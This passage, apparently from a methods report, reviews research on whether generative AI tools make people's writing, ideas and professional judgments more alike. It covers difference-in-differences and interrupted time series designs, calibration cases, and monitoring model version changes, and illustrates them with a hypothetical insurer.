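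Change.org, a website where anyone can start a petition, provides an unusually clear example of a staggered rollout. In 2023 the company added a tool that uses an OpenAI model to draft a petition from a short description of the cause. Users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada had it from October 2, but Australians did not get it until late December. For *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 and studied the eleven weeks in which Australians lacked the tool.

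The main comparison uses about 279,000 petitions in English, from the 65 weeks before Change.org began testing the tool and the eleven weeks after the full launch. The researchers left out the 26 weeks of testing in between, because they didn't know which users had the tool then. They fitted the equation

$$Y_{c,t}=\alpha_c+\lambda_t+\beta\,\text{Treated}_{c,t}+\varepsilon_{c,t}$$

where $Y_{c,t}$ is a measurement for country $c$ in week $t$. The term $\alpha_c$ absorbs lasting differences between countries, and $\lambda_t$ absorbs whatever happened everywhere in a given week. $\text{Treated}_{c,t}$ is 1 if the country had the tool that week and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ is the effect of having it, and $\varepsilon_{c,t}$ is random error. This is the insurer's subtraction, extended to many weeks.

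To measure narrowing, the researchers calculated the mean pairwise similarity of all petitions from the same country and week. This similarity averaged 0.240 before the tool was available. Access to the tool raised it by 0.056, or 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.049 to 0.063.

Corpus and colleagues preregistered their study, publicly recording the analyses they planned before doing them. Those plans covered wording and outcomes, but the researchers added the analysis of similarity later. Added analyses deserve more caution because researchers can report only the ones that find an effect. A lucky choice is less likely here because the measure is standard and the effect was steady at about 0.05 from week to week.

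The researchers checked the parallel-trends assumption for wording and outcomes, and found no significant difference between earlier trends in Australia and those in the other countries. They also repeated the analysis with a false launch date in October 2022. New Zealand and India got the tool late too, but their earlier trends were too different for a direct comparison, so the researchers built an artificial comparison country from a weighted mix of Australia, New Zealand and India. They report that these checks supported their results for wording and outcomes.

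The main weakness is that a single country served as the control. The researchers based the narrow confidence interval on variation between months, so it doesn't account for anything peculiar to Australia in those eleven weeks. For example, war broke out between Israel and Hamas in the first week, and a wave of petitions about it could have made petitions more alike in some countries than in others. The war probably doesn't explain the result, since the overall mix of topics hardly changed. But an insurer with four offices, only one of them still waiting for the assistant, has the same reason to be wary of a narrow interval.

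It is also unclear in what way the petitions became more alike. They were about different causes, so the similarity score doesn't measure agreement on a common question. The tool added about 54 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long, and verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles. These changes alone could make a petition about a bus stop more similar to one about whales.

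The more similar petitions were no more successful. Independent raters assessed 417 petitions on a five-point scale and gave those written with access to the tool scores about 0.7 points higher for both writing quality and persuasiveness. But the estimated change in the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days was −2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −6.4 to 1.3. Better-written petitions were more likely to attract a comment before the tool was introduced, but not afterward. Corpus and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that people who put less work into a petition may feel less attached to it and promote it less.

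The same people wrote differently once they had the tool. The researchers compared the first and second petitions of 4,611 people in the three countries with early access. The second petition was 39% longer than the first among people who gained access between the two, but only 6% or 7% longer among people who had the tool both times or neither time. The number of people writing petitions also stayed within the range that the researchers forecast from earlier data, which suggests that the tool didn't simply attract different writers.

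The results for comments in this group are harder to interpret. The odds of receiving a comment fell by 25% from the first petition to the second for people who gained access to the tool in between, but they fell by 34% for people who had it both times, so gaining access may not have caused the drop. The check covered wording and outcomes but not similarity. An insurer can improve on it by calculating the spread only among adjusters who took part in both audits.

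### Access, use and hidden use

The figure of 0.056 is the effect of having access to the tool, not the effect of using it. Corpus and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize AI-written petitions. In the last week before Australians got the tool, it flagged 67.9% of petitions in the countries with access and 27.7% in Australia. Some of the flagged Australian petitions were presumably classifier errors, and others came from outside tools such as ChatGPT. The study therefore compares a population where most people used AI with one where some already did.

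Partial use matters more for similarity than for most outcomes, because similarity is measured between pairs of people. If 68% of people use a tool, both members use it in only 46% of pairs. If the tool makes two texts more alike only when both writers used it, the average effect across all pairs would more than double with everyone using it.

The main analysis should compare teams according to whether the company gave them the assistant, and should also report how many people used it. Comparing adjusters who use the assistant with those who ignore it could mislead, because adjusters choose whether to use it, and those who ignore it may be veterans whose valuations were always unusual.

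Waiting teams may also use AI without telling anyone. An adjuster can paste a claim into ChatGPT on a phone, and the company will record the judgment as unaided. Suppose this is why the spread in the insurer's waiting teams fell from 17 to 15. The estimate of −6 would still be the right one for deciding whether to buy the assistant, given what staff already do. But it would understate how much AI has narrowed judgments altogether, and −8 would be closer. An anonymous survey of both groups at each audit would help the company tell these situations apart.

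### Effects that change with experience

An adjuster may trust the assistant more after a hundred good suggestions, or stop reading it after a few bad ones. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that capture such changes. They wrote their definitions for the outcomes of individual decisions, such as whether a patient does well, but the same comparisons work for the spread in a team. Suppose that the insurer audits four groups of teams on the same day, six months into the trial:

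| The teams' experience of the assistant | Spread |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 15 |
| Get it today for the first time | 11 |
| Have had it for six months | 9 |
| Had it for six months, but work without it today | 12 |

The *global effect* compares teams that have always had the assistant with teams that never have (9 − 15 = −6). It is the sum of the *immediate effect*, which is what the assistant does on first use (11 − 15 = −4), and the *habituation effect*, which is what experience with it adds (9 − 11 = −2). A global effect of −6 could also come from an immediate effect of −10 and a habituation effect of +4, if adjusters gradually lost interest in the suggestions. The company would then expect less narrowing in the future, rather than more.

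The *skilling effect* compares teams that have just lost the assistant with teams that never had it. Here it is 12 − 15 = −3, so some of the narrowing persists when adjusters work without the assistant. When the measure is accuracy, Wang and Baiocchi interpret a negative skilling effect as a loss of skill. A smaller spread is harder to interpret, because the adjusters may have learned something true or picked up the same mistake.

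The proposed "double wedge" design is meant to estimate all four effects. Some participants always have the assistant, some never do, some start at different times, and some stop at different times. Over five periods this takes at least ten participants, which for the insurer means ten teams, more than most companies can spare. A simpler way to approximate the skilling effect is to compare unaided first estimates from teams that have had the assistant with estimates from teams that haven't. This is only an approximation because an adjuster who knows a suggestion is coming may put less effort into the first estimate.

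Many trials instead show each person the recommendation on some cases and hide it on others. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this design gives a biased estimate of the global effect if each exposure changes later decisions in a consistent direction. Someone who sees the assistant's suggestion on half of all claims has half as many chances to become dependent on it as someone who sees it on every claim. They also apply what they learned from the assistant to the claims without it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with changing behavior at all.

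Their method assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial and recommends a single decision. Companies that sell language models update them often, so the insurer should try to use one version for the whole trial. Otherwise it can't tell whether the adjusters changed or the assistant did.

### What a company can estimate before the rollout

Testing the assistant without any staff is much quicker. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compare how similar a model's answers are to one another with how similar unaided people's answers are. They rescale cosine similarity so that it runs from 0 to 1. If $\kappa^A$ is the average similarity between two of the model's answers and $\kappa^H$ is the average between two people's answers, the diversity ratio is

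$$\rho=\frac{1-\kappa^A}{1-\kappa^H}$$

(This $\rho$ is unrelated to the correlations in earlier sections.) A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's, and a lower ratio means they vary less.

They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, unusual uses for objects, and slogans for a smartphone. All nine ratios were below 1. The lowest they highlight was 0.179, for GPT-5.4's slogans, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about 0.86 between two of the model's slogans and 0.19 between two people's. The measurements also required few answers, since going from 40 to 50 changed the model's average similarity by no more than about 0.1%.

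The size of the gap depended heavily on the measure. For unusual uses of objects, Claude's ratio was 0.309 with embeddings, but 0.715 when the researchers counted how often two answers named the same underlying use. Instructions also mattered. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to answer as people with various personalities, its ratio for slogans rose to about 0.93. A company should therefore use the questions its staff actually type and a measure that fits the kind of similarity it cares about.

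How well would such a test predict the effect on people? Azad and Baten collected no data on people using the models, and they acknowledge that users may select and edit what they read. The anchoring model from the first section shows how much this matters. If the adjusters' unaided figures have a standard deviation $\sigma_u$, the assistant's suggestions have a standard deviation $\sigma_s$, and the two are unrelated, the final figures have a standard deviation of

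$$\sqrt{(1-w)^2\sigma_u^2+w^2\sigma_s^2}$$

where $w$ is again the weight on the suggestion. Take an unaided spread of 17 and a spread of 3 among suggestions for the same claim. If adjusters give the suggestion a weight of 0.2, the final spread is about 14. With a weight of 0.8, it is about 4. The test supplies $\sigma_s$, but the company still needs a small pilot with its own adjusters to find $w$.

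The formula also shows that a ratio of 1 is not necessarily safe. Azad and Baten show that a model at this level adds no excess similarity, but their argument is about the model's own answers. When people average those answers with their own, the spread can still fall. If the suggestions vary as much as the adjusters' estimates, with a standard deviation of 17, and every adjuster moves halfway to the suggestion, the final standard deviation is 12. So although a low ratio is a good reason to run a trial, one may still be needed when the ratio is high.

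### Experiments inside companies

Very few randomized experiments inside companies report whether an assistant made people's work more or less varied. The two best-known, at Procter & Gamble and the Boston Consulting Group, were mainly about performance.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes the Procter & Gamble experiment. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, 791 employees developed ideas for real problems in their own business units. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. The researchers randomly gave some individuals and pairs a tool built on GPT-4, and didn't tell participants that others were working under different conditions. Because each person or pair worked separately, they were unlikely to influence the others, so the researchers didn't need to randomize whole departments.

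The tool improved the proposals, as rated by experts who didn't know who had used it. Compared with individuals without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, pairs without AI 0.24 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher.

Without AI, technical specialists working alone proposed more technical ideas than commercial specialists did, but with AI this difference disappeared. Pairs without AI tended to make either technical or commercial proposals, while the proposals of pairs with AI formed a single cluster in between. AI thus narrowed the differences between the professions, which the company may well have wanted, since it had complained of a cultural divide between the two groups.

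The researchers argue that AI did not make quality more uniform, because the gap between the best and worst of each participant's five initial ideas stayed about the same. But that gap compares the quality of ideas from a single person or pair, so it can't show whether different people proposed the same thing. In an endnote, the researchers report that the solutions people produced with AI were more similar to one another in meaning, but they give no figure. Many participants kept more than 75% of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, although some kept none, so the similarity probably came partly from text that people copied directly.

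The experiment can't show how these effects develop with experience, because each person took part for only a day. The participants also weren't new to AI. About 80% of those working alone already had access to ChatGPT at work, which suggests that an office without AI would now be hard to find.

In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, 758 consultants first did a similar task without AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. On a task chosen because the model handled it badly, those with GPT-4 were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer. An early version of the paper also reported that the consultants' ideas were more alike when they used GPT-4. As at Procter & Gamble, participants did special exercises rather than months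 of ordinary work.

Other experiments with teams have concentrated on productivity. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one in which teams whose members each had their own AI performed no better than teams that shared one. In another experiment, by Ju and Aral, online ads designed by two people drew about as many clicks as ads designed by a person and an AI. Companies have rarely published the kind of evidence an insurer would collect by following eight teams for a year and including the same claims in every team's audit.

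## Following convergence over months and years

Once every adjuster has the assistant, no team is left for comparison. The insurer then has to compare its staff's judgments with their own past judgments, which works only if it keeps measuring the same thing in the same way.

### Repeating the same cases

Breast screening in Britain shows that regular testing of professional judgment is practical. Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which provides a set of 60 new cases twice a year, according to *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023). For *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, an AI system later read the mammograms of 600 patients from ten consecutive sets between 2012 and 2023. New cases are good for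 testing skill because nobody can remember the answers. But if readers agreed more in one round than in the last, the cases might have been easier.

To track spread, the insurer should therefore repeat its cases, rotating them so that adjusters don't remember the files. Suppose it has 40 adjusters and sets aside 24 files as *calibration cases*. It splits the files into four sets of six and the adjusters into four groups of ten, and each quarter every group judges a different set. Each file then gets ten judgments a quarter, and nobody sees the same file again for a year. The insurer can compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, when the same people judged the same files. It can also mix the files into ordinary work so that adjusters treat them normally. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes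 how exam boards often do this with answers that experts have already scored.

Each quarter's spread needs an error bar. If figures follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of ten judgments is typically off by about 24%. Averaging over 24 files reduces the error to about 5% if an adjuster's deviations on different files are unrelated, but only to about 12% if an adjuster who is generous on one file is equally generous on the rest. To estimate the actual error, an analyst can draw adjusters at random with replacement from each group, keeping each person's six figures together, then recalculate the spread and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the error bar.

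Plotting the unaided and final figures separately helps explain any convergence. If only the final figures converge, adjusters are probably following the assistant more closely rather than learning its way of valuing claims.

Someone who checks the chart every quarter will eventually see a fall caused by chance. With a 5% false-alarm rate per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years is 46%, if the checks are independent. Companies that use one AI model to score another's answers commonly repeat a standard significance test after every new score. In the experiments in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), this raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams where nothing had changed. The insurer can guard against false alarms by deciding in advance which quarters will count, or by using a stricter threshold for each check.

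### Separating a sudden drop from a change of slope

An *interrupted time series* estimates the trend before a known date, extends it beyond that date, and compares the later measurements with the extension. If $Y_t$ is the spread in quarter $t$ and the assistant arrives in quarter $t_0$, the equation is

$$Y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1t+\beta_2X_t+\beta_3(t-t_0)X_t+e_t$$

Here $X_t$ is 0 before the assistant arrives and 1 afterward. The coefficient $\beta_0$ is the starting level, $\beta_1$ is the change per quarter before the assistant arrives, $\beta_2$ is the sudden change on arrival, and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope afterward. The error $e_t$ is whatever the lines don't explain.

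Suppose the spread starts at 18 and falls by 0.1 a quarter. Adjusters get the assistant in quarter 8, when the spread drops by 4 and begins to fall by an extra 0.3 a quarter. A year later, the spread would have been 16.8 on the old trend, but the equation gives 11.6. The sudden drop accounts for 4 of the 5.2 difference, and the steeper slope accounts for the other 1.2. One would expect a sudden drop if adjusters adopted the suggestions from the first day, and a steeper slope if they gradually came to trust them.

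Published versions of the equation differ in the last term, which changes the meaning of $\beta_2$. *The effect of generic market entry on antibiotic prescriptions* uses the form above. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), a tutorial, has $\beta_3tX_t$ as the last term. The fitted lines are identical, but $\beta_2$ in the tutorial's version is the gap between the lines at $t=0$, long before the assistant arrived. In the example it would be −1.6, and an analyst who read it as the sudden drop would underestimate the drop by more than half.

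Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise deciding before looking at the data whether to expect a drop, a change of slope or both, because trying each makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. They set no minimum number of measurements. Their example, on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, uses 59 months of hospital admissions and shows an 11% fall in acute coronary events. The insurer would need almost 15 years of quarterly audits to collect as many points, so auditing a few cases every month may work better than auditing many every quarter.

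Neighboring months also tend to resemble each other, so a series is less informative than its length suggests. Analysts often account for this by letting each error depend on the one before, so that $e_t=\phi e_{t-1}+u_t$, where $u_t$ is new random error. If $\phi$ is 0.5, 16 measurements estimate an average about as precisely as five independent ones.

The equation also can't separate the assistant's effect from that of anything else that happened in the same quarter. If the insurer issued a price list that quarter, it needs a second series that the list affected but the assistant didn't, such as the spread on a type of claim for which adjusters don't use the assistant. It can then subtract that series from the first, which is difference-in-differences again.

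Without audits from before the rollout, no regression can recover the original drop in spread, but the insurer can still study later interruptions, including ones it creates. Lopez Bernal and colleagues mention designs that introduce a measure and then withdraw it, and the insurer could switch off the assistant for one round of calibration cases. If the spread rises sharply, the assistant was keeping it low. If it doesn't, either the assistant had little effect or adjusters have learned to judge cases as it does, and the insurer can't tell which from this test.

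### Writing style before and after ChatGPT

Old documents can sometimes replace the missing audits. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analyzed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. Three of the datasets begin in January 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT launched. They contain about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles from Patch, and 80,000 abstracts of computer science papers.

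The researchers scored the complexity of each text on five features, including the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated how much each feature varied among texts from the same month, averaged the five variances, and fitted the equation above with ChatGPT's launch as the interruption:

| Texts | Earlier trend | Sudden change | Change in slope |
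|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | −0.0008 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.0014 |
| Local news | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0022 |
| Reddit stories | −0.0002 (not significant) | +0.42 (not significant) | −0.0021 |

Only local news shows a sudden drop. The slope turned downward in all three series, though the result for news is barely significant (p = 0.049). The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT existed.

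The slopes probably look tiny next to the sudden changes because the two are in different units. The study describes time as measured in months, but the standard errors of the slopes are about thirty times smaller than monthly steps would give, so the slopes are probably per day. The sudden changes seem to be in standard deviations of each series. If both readings are right, the extra decline after the launch is a substantial 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations a year.

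To check whether AI use might be the cause, the researchers ran a detector on the texts and tested whether the share it flagged as AI-written helped predict later variance. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories but not for news, the only series with a sudden drop. The Reddit test is also fragile, because it used the previous 20 months of both the flagged share and the variance, and so estimated 41 coefficients from 62 months of data. None of the three series has a comparison group. The later decline fits the spread of AI writing tools, but a change in who posts on these sites could also have contributed.

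In a second experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish or rephrase 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. They report that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%. Not every combination of model and instruction had this effect. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, for instance, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, though the increase was not significant.

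The rewritten texts retained their core content. Across all seven datasets, 87% of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to their originals. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs themselves and rated them 2.97 on average, where 3 meant only minor differences in information. The study is therefore evidence of narrowing only in writing style.

### Chatbot users and new model versions

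Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for narrowing in what people write about. They were interested in a feedback loop, in which a model learns opinions from its users, repeats them to other users, and learns from those users in turn. If each side treats the other's opinion as independent evidence, everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. In their mathematical model, one assistant exchanges estimates with $N-1$ users, gives each user's opinion a weight of $\lambda_1$, and receives a weight of $\lambda_2$ from each user. The group ends up confident in a wrong answer if

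$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The insurer would create such a loop if it regularly retrained its assistant on payments that adjusters made with the assistant's help.

The researchers looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, through a website other than ChatGPT's own. They extracted the concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches. Their diversity score is near 1 if two randomly chosen concepts usually lie on distant branches, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

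The data cover three dates on which the website switched to a newer model version. At each date, the researchers tested whether the trend in diversity changed slope abruptly, a method known as a *regression kink design*. It resembles an interrupted time series with a change of slope but no sudden drop. The reasoning is that most other influences change gradually, so an abrupt change in slope on the day of the switch suggests that the new version caused it.

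On the main measure, the slope of the diversity trend decreased at all three switches. However, over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. Other measures of diversity mostly supported the changes in slope at two of the switches and gave ambiguous results for the third.

Messages can become less varied without anyone's views changing, because the mix of users and tasks changes. A new version may attract programmers and drive away people who want to discuss religion, or the same people may move their harder questions from one model to another. To account for changes in who uses the model, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages with their own earlier ones, adjusting for time, language and other factors. Diversity was lower after version switches on all six measures, but the difference was statistically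 significant on only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

Users may still have brought different tasks, and the researchers describe their evidence as early-stage. Even a definite fall would be hard to interpret, since someone who asks a chatbot about fewer political subjects may hold the same opinions as before. Calibration cases avoid much of this problem because the company chooses the questions and knows who answered them.

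### Why a group needs a solo reference

Adjusters consult the assistant, but they also influence one another, and their answers can change simply from answering the same kind of question again. An experiment with AI agents shows how large this last effect can be. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 agents discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration and elections for ten rounds. All the agents in a group ran on the same small language model but had different roles and starting opinions. In each round after the first, each agent read its own previous reply and those of the agents it was connected to, and stated its opinion again. A separate model placed every opinion on a scale from −1 to 1.

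For each group, the researchers also ran a *solo reference*, in which the same agents started from the same first replies but afterward saw only their own. The variance of opinions fell even there:

| Condition | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 10 | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% |
| Each agent reads about six others, mostly nearby | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% |
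| Two loosely connected communities | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% |
| Every agent reads all the others | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% |

Variance fell by 0.498, or 86%, when each agent read all the others, and by 0.249 when agents worked alone, so only half of the fall can be attributed to agents reading one another. Without the solo runs, the whole fall might have been attributed to mutual influence. Groups ended with less variance than their solo reference in 98 of 108 runs.

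Almost all of the solo loss in variance came between the first and second rounds. Fadel and colleagues suggest that a change in instructions may be partly responsible, because agents were told to match the strength of their wording to the strength of their opinion in the first round only. A solo reference is useful here too, since it captures such effects of the procedure along with the agents' own drift.

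These were language models, so the percentages don't predict how quickly a department of people would converge, but the insurer could use the same design. Between two audits, half of its adjusters could discuss a set of files with colleagues while the other half reconsider the same files alone, with both groups using the assistant as usual. Only the extra narrowing in the group that discussed the files would be due to discussion. To measure the assistant's effect, the insurer would also need some adjusters to reconsider the files alone and without it.

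### False alarms and how to check them

Staff turnover can reduce spread when people with unusual judgments leave. Suppose the judgments of 16 adjusters have a standard deviation of 10 around the average, while two veterans are always 30 above it and another two are always 30 below. The standard deviation for all 20 is about 16. When the four veterans retire, it falls to 10, although nobody has changed their mind. New staff can also differ systematically from the people they join. Chen (2016) reports in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* that, on the same PERFORMS cases, 59 new readers detected 72% of cancers on average, compared with 86% for 726 experienced readers. If the fall in spread disappears among people who took part in both audits, turnover explains it.

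New templates or training can make people agree more, even without AI, by giving them clearer instructions. In exam marking, replacing vague scoring rules with specific ones has improved agreement by up to 30%, according to the Center for Assessment. Changes in procedure can also affect agreement. NCES, the US education statistics agency, reports that agreement between markers of a national writing test differed significantly between 2002 and 2007. The main reason was that markers often discussed difficult answers in pairs or groups in 2002 but scored every answer individually in 2007.

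The insurer should keep a dated list of such changes and avoid making them in the same quarter as a change to the assistant. It can test a template by having a random half of the adjusters use the old one for a round of calibration cases. Since it can't undo training, it can train people in random order, as in a stepped-wedge trial.

A change in the mix of cases can look like convergence. Calibration cases prevent this problem, but the company may also want to follow its routine work, for example by having a second adjuster value a sample of each month's claims. Suppose two adjusters differ by 20% on roofs and 10% on kitchens. If roofs make up 70% of the sample one year and 30% the next, with kitchens making up the rest, the average difference falls from 17% to 13% with no change in either type. The company can correct for this by calculating the spread for each type and combining the results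 with the same weights every year.

Calibration files also become outdated. A builder's estimate from three years ago lists old prices, and adjusters may disagree about how to update them. The company can replace a few files each year and use the old and new ones together for one quarter to compare them. Scorers at NAEP, the national assessment that includes the writing test, similarly link results across years by rescoring answers from an earlier assessment.

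A new version of the assistant can change everyone's judgments at once. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference, and counted how often each gave one of the two favorable ratings on a four-point scale. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% favorably, while Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated only 10% favorably. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from unfavorable to favorable in either comparison. Rerunning the same version on about 24 papers changed one to five verdicts, so chance can't explain the difference.

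Telling the two Opus versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not close the gap between them, which was still 79 percentage points on the smaller sample. The versions agreed much more about which papers were stronger. On 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, even though their shares of favorable ratings were 44 points apart. Objections also differed across versions. Opus 4.6 questioned a paper's novelty in 18% of its reviews, while later Claude models did so in 46% to 83%.

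If adjusters relied on an assistant that changed this much, their payments could all move together while the spread stayed the same. The company would notice only if it also tracked the average payment on each calibration case. An update can also narrow judgments without making staff more reliant on the assistant. In the anchoring model from the previous section, with an unaided spread of 17 and a weight of 0.8 on the suggestion, suppose a new version reduces the spread of suggestions for the same claim from 6 to 3. The spread of final figures then falls from 5.9 to 4.2. This narrowing is real, but the weights calculated from adjusters' first and final figures would still be 0.8, so it would be wrong to conclude that they had stopped thinking for themselves.

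To check for such a change, the company can run the assistant alone on the calibration cases whenever its version changes, several times each with the old and new versions, and compare the suggestions. Li uses the same idea to detect changes in an AI judge. Because the cases and human answers stay fixed, only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores and the human ones. In 60 test runs with a real change of version, the method detected the change every time and never misclassified it as a change in the product under evaluation. Guo also recommends fixing and reporting the model version, and revalidating any score threshold against human decisions for each new version.

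Vendors don't always announce updates. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) say in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that most updates go unmonitored because existing tests are too expensive to run regularly. Their test asks the model for a single *token*, a word or piece of a word, and records the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. By comparing average probabilities over time, they could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. An insurer whose vendor provides these probabilities could run the test every day and repeat the calibration cases only when the test detects a change.

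## What experiments on writing and idea generation have found

An insurer that starts repeating its calibration cases today will wait a year before the same adjusters judge the same files again, and until then it has to rely on other people's experiments. Since 2023, researchers have published about twenty studies that compared people writing or brainstorming with and without generative AI and measured how similar their texts or ideas were. Most found that AI made them more similar, but the size of the effect varied greatly, and a few found no effect or the reverse.

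### The first experiments

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, was one of the earliest of these experiments. People wrote argumentative essays alone, with suggestions from GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The researchers compared the wording and main points of different people's essays on the same topic. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than essays written alone, but those written with plain GPT-3 were not. The extra similarity came from the text InstructGPT supplied, and the passages people wrote themselves were as varied as in essays written alone.

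For *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (2024), Anderson, Shah and Kreminski had 36 people come up with ideas using ChatGPT and using Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice for artists who are stuck. Different people's ideas were more similar in meaning when they used ChatGPT than when they used the cards. The cards were also a creative aid, so having help can't by itself explain the difference. People had more ideas with ChatGPT, and more detailed ones, but felt less responsible for them.

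The best-known early experiment is in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, by Doshi and Hauser (2024). They asked 293 people to write very short stories. One group worked alone, another could get one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five. Other people, who judged each story on its own, rated the stories by writers with access to AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable. The less creative writers gained the most.

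Doshi and Hauser measured narrowing by how similar stories were to the centroid. Similarity was about 10% higher in the groups with AI ideas. They liken the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the model but readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories. A manager who assessed stories one at a time would notice the improvement but miss the narrowing.

### The toy made from a brick and a fan

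Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung ran six randomized experiments on whether ChatGPT helps people with small creative problems. ChatGPT raised rated creativity by between 0.32 and 1.88 standard deviations, as Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues note in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalyzed the answers from five of these experiments to measure how much they varied.

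In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that some used ChatGPT, some relied on their own ideas, and some combined their own ideas with web searches. Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that 94% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT overlapped with someone else's, and that nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". All of the ideas from people who worked without AI were unique.

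How can the gap be so large? A figure like this requires a rule for when two ideas count as the same. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, used a cosine similarity of 0.8. By their measure, two travel sewing kits with slightly different contents scored 0.82 and counted as one idea, while a heated mug and a desk lamp scored 0.36 and counted as two. An idea stops being unique as soon as it matches any other idea in the set. If the chance that two ideas match is $q$, and matches are unrelated, the chance that an idea is unique among $n$ is

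$$(1-q)^{n-1}$$

A moderate rise in the average similarity between ideas can greatly reduce the share that are unique. Suppose that 40 people each propose a toy, and that an idea counts as unique if its similarity to each of the other 39 is below 0.8. Suppose also that the similarities between pairs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the average similarity is 0.50, only about 0.13% of pairs reach 0.8, and 95% of the ideas are unique. If the average is 0.65, 6.7% of pairs reach 0.8, and only about 7% of the ideas are unique.

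The percentage of unique ideas also depends on how the matches are arranged. If eleven of the 40 people propose the same castle and everyone else proposes something different, about 7% of pairs match again, but 73% of the ideas are unique. Two sets with the same low percentage can contain very different numbers of distinct ideas. If 6 of 100 toys are unique and the other 94 form 47 matching pairs, the set contains 53 different toys. If the other 94 are all castles, it contains seven. An insurer that calculates this percentage for its fraud readers should also report the cutoff, the number of reports and the number of different problems they raise.

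The rest of the reanalysis also found less variety, though the results are less dramatic. Ideas from people who used ChatGPT were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons, but the comparisons are not independent, because many of them apply different measures to the same ideas. One experiment showed no clear drop, and the researchers suggest that its task left too little room for variety, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*. They also noticed that people often typed similar prompts, so the model was not the only source of similarity. Adjusters who paste the same claim form into the same assistant would be giving it even more similar prompts.

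Terwiesch and colleagues have some evidence on whether the lost variety was worth having, from potential customers' ratings of the product ideas described earlier. Students explored areas that GPT-4 missed, but the further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy the product, on average. Yet students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that were above the median for both appeal and novelty. A company that replaced its students with GPT-4 would get better ideas on average, but it would give up half of the ones that were both appealing and unusual.

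### Two estimates of the average effect

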